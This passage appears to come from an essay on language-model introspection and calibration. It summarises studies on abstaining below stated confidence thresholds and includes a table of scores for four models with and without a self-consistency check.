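Song, Hu and Mahowald tested open models and reached a negative conclusion about a kind of knowledge closer to token probabilities in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025). Their result is compatible with Lindsey's, since the two studies involved different models and different internal states. Neither kind of failure follows from computable analysis. A programmer could give any of these models a tool that reads its stored token probabilities, and the model could then copy the number into its answer.

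### Instructions to answer only above a stated confidence

Users may care less about the probability a model reports than about whether it abstains at the right times. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes stating a confidence threshold in each question. Researchers can then test when a model abstains by comparing its accuracy and error rates at different thresholds, without asking it for a probability. The paper calls a model that adjusts correctly to the threshold "behaviorally calibrated".

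Some models respond to instructions to abstain below a confidence threshold only when the instructions are worded in certain ways. Kumaran and colleagues told models to answer only if their confidence was above a threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. With the wording they used for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. They then tried 20 paraphrases, and with 13 of them Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions when the threshold was 100%. No confidence can be above 100%, so a model that followed the instruction exactly would have abstained every time. The paraphrases didn't change the threshold, so these differences reflect how the model handles instructions, not how hard it is to tell whether its confidence is above the threshold.

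*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature* in 2026, reports a larger test. In February 2026, researchers gave 4,326 short factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They stated each threshold (0, 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9) as the credit a model would get for abstaining. This creates the same incentive as giving no credit for abstaining and deducting 0, 1, 3 or 9 points for a wrong answer.

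The researchers also tried a simple check in which the model answered each question twice, judged whether its two answers were consistent, and abstained if they weren't. The table gives the average scores when a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 1 point and abstaining earned 0.

| Model | Threshold not stated | Threshold stated | Threshold stated, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
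| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the threshold raised every model's score, and adding the check raised it further. Two samples are far too few to locate a probability near a threshold, but they can catch many answers that the model would not repeat. The researchers used each model's default settings and didn't equalise costs, so the table is a better guide to the effect of the instructions than to which model is best.

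All four models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but not often enough. Without the check, every model's average score was below zero at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, so each would have scored higher by never answering. A negative score at either threshold means that the share of the model's answers that were right was below that threshold.

Overconfidence is a much more likely explanation for these scores, and better training could reduce it. Difficulty in telling whether a credence near the threshold is above or below it could hardly explain them, because mistakes there lower the expected score only slightly under this kind of scoring. A well-calibrated model would also gain points on the questions where its credence was clearly above the threshold.
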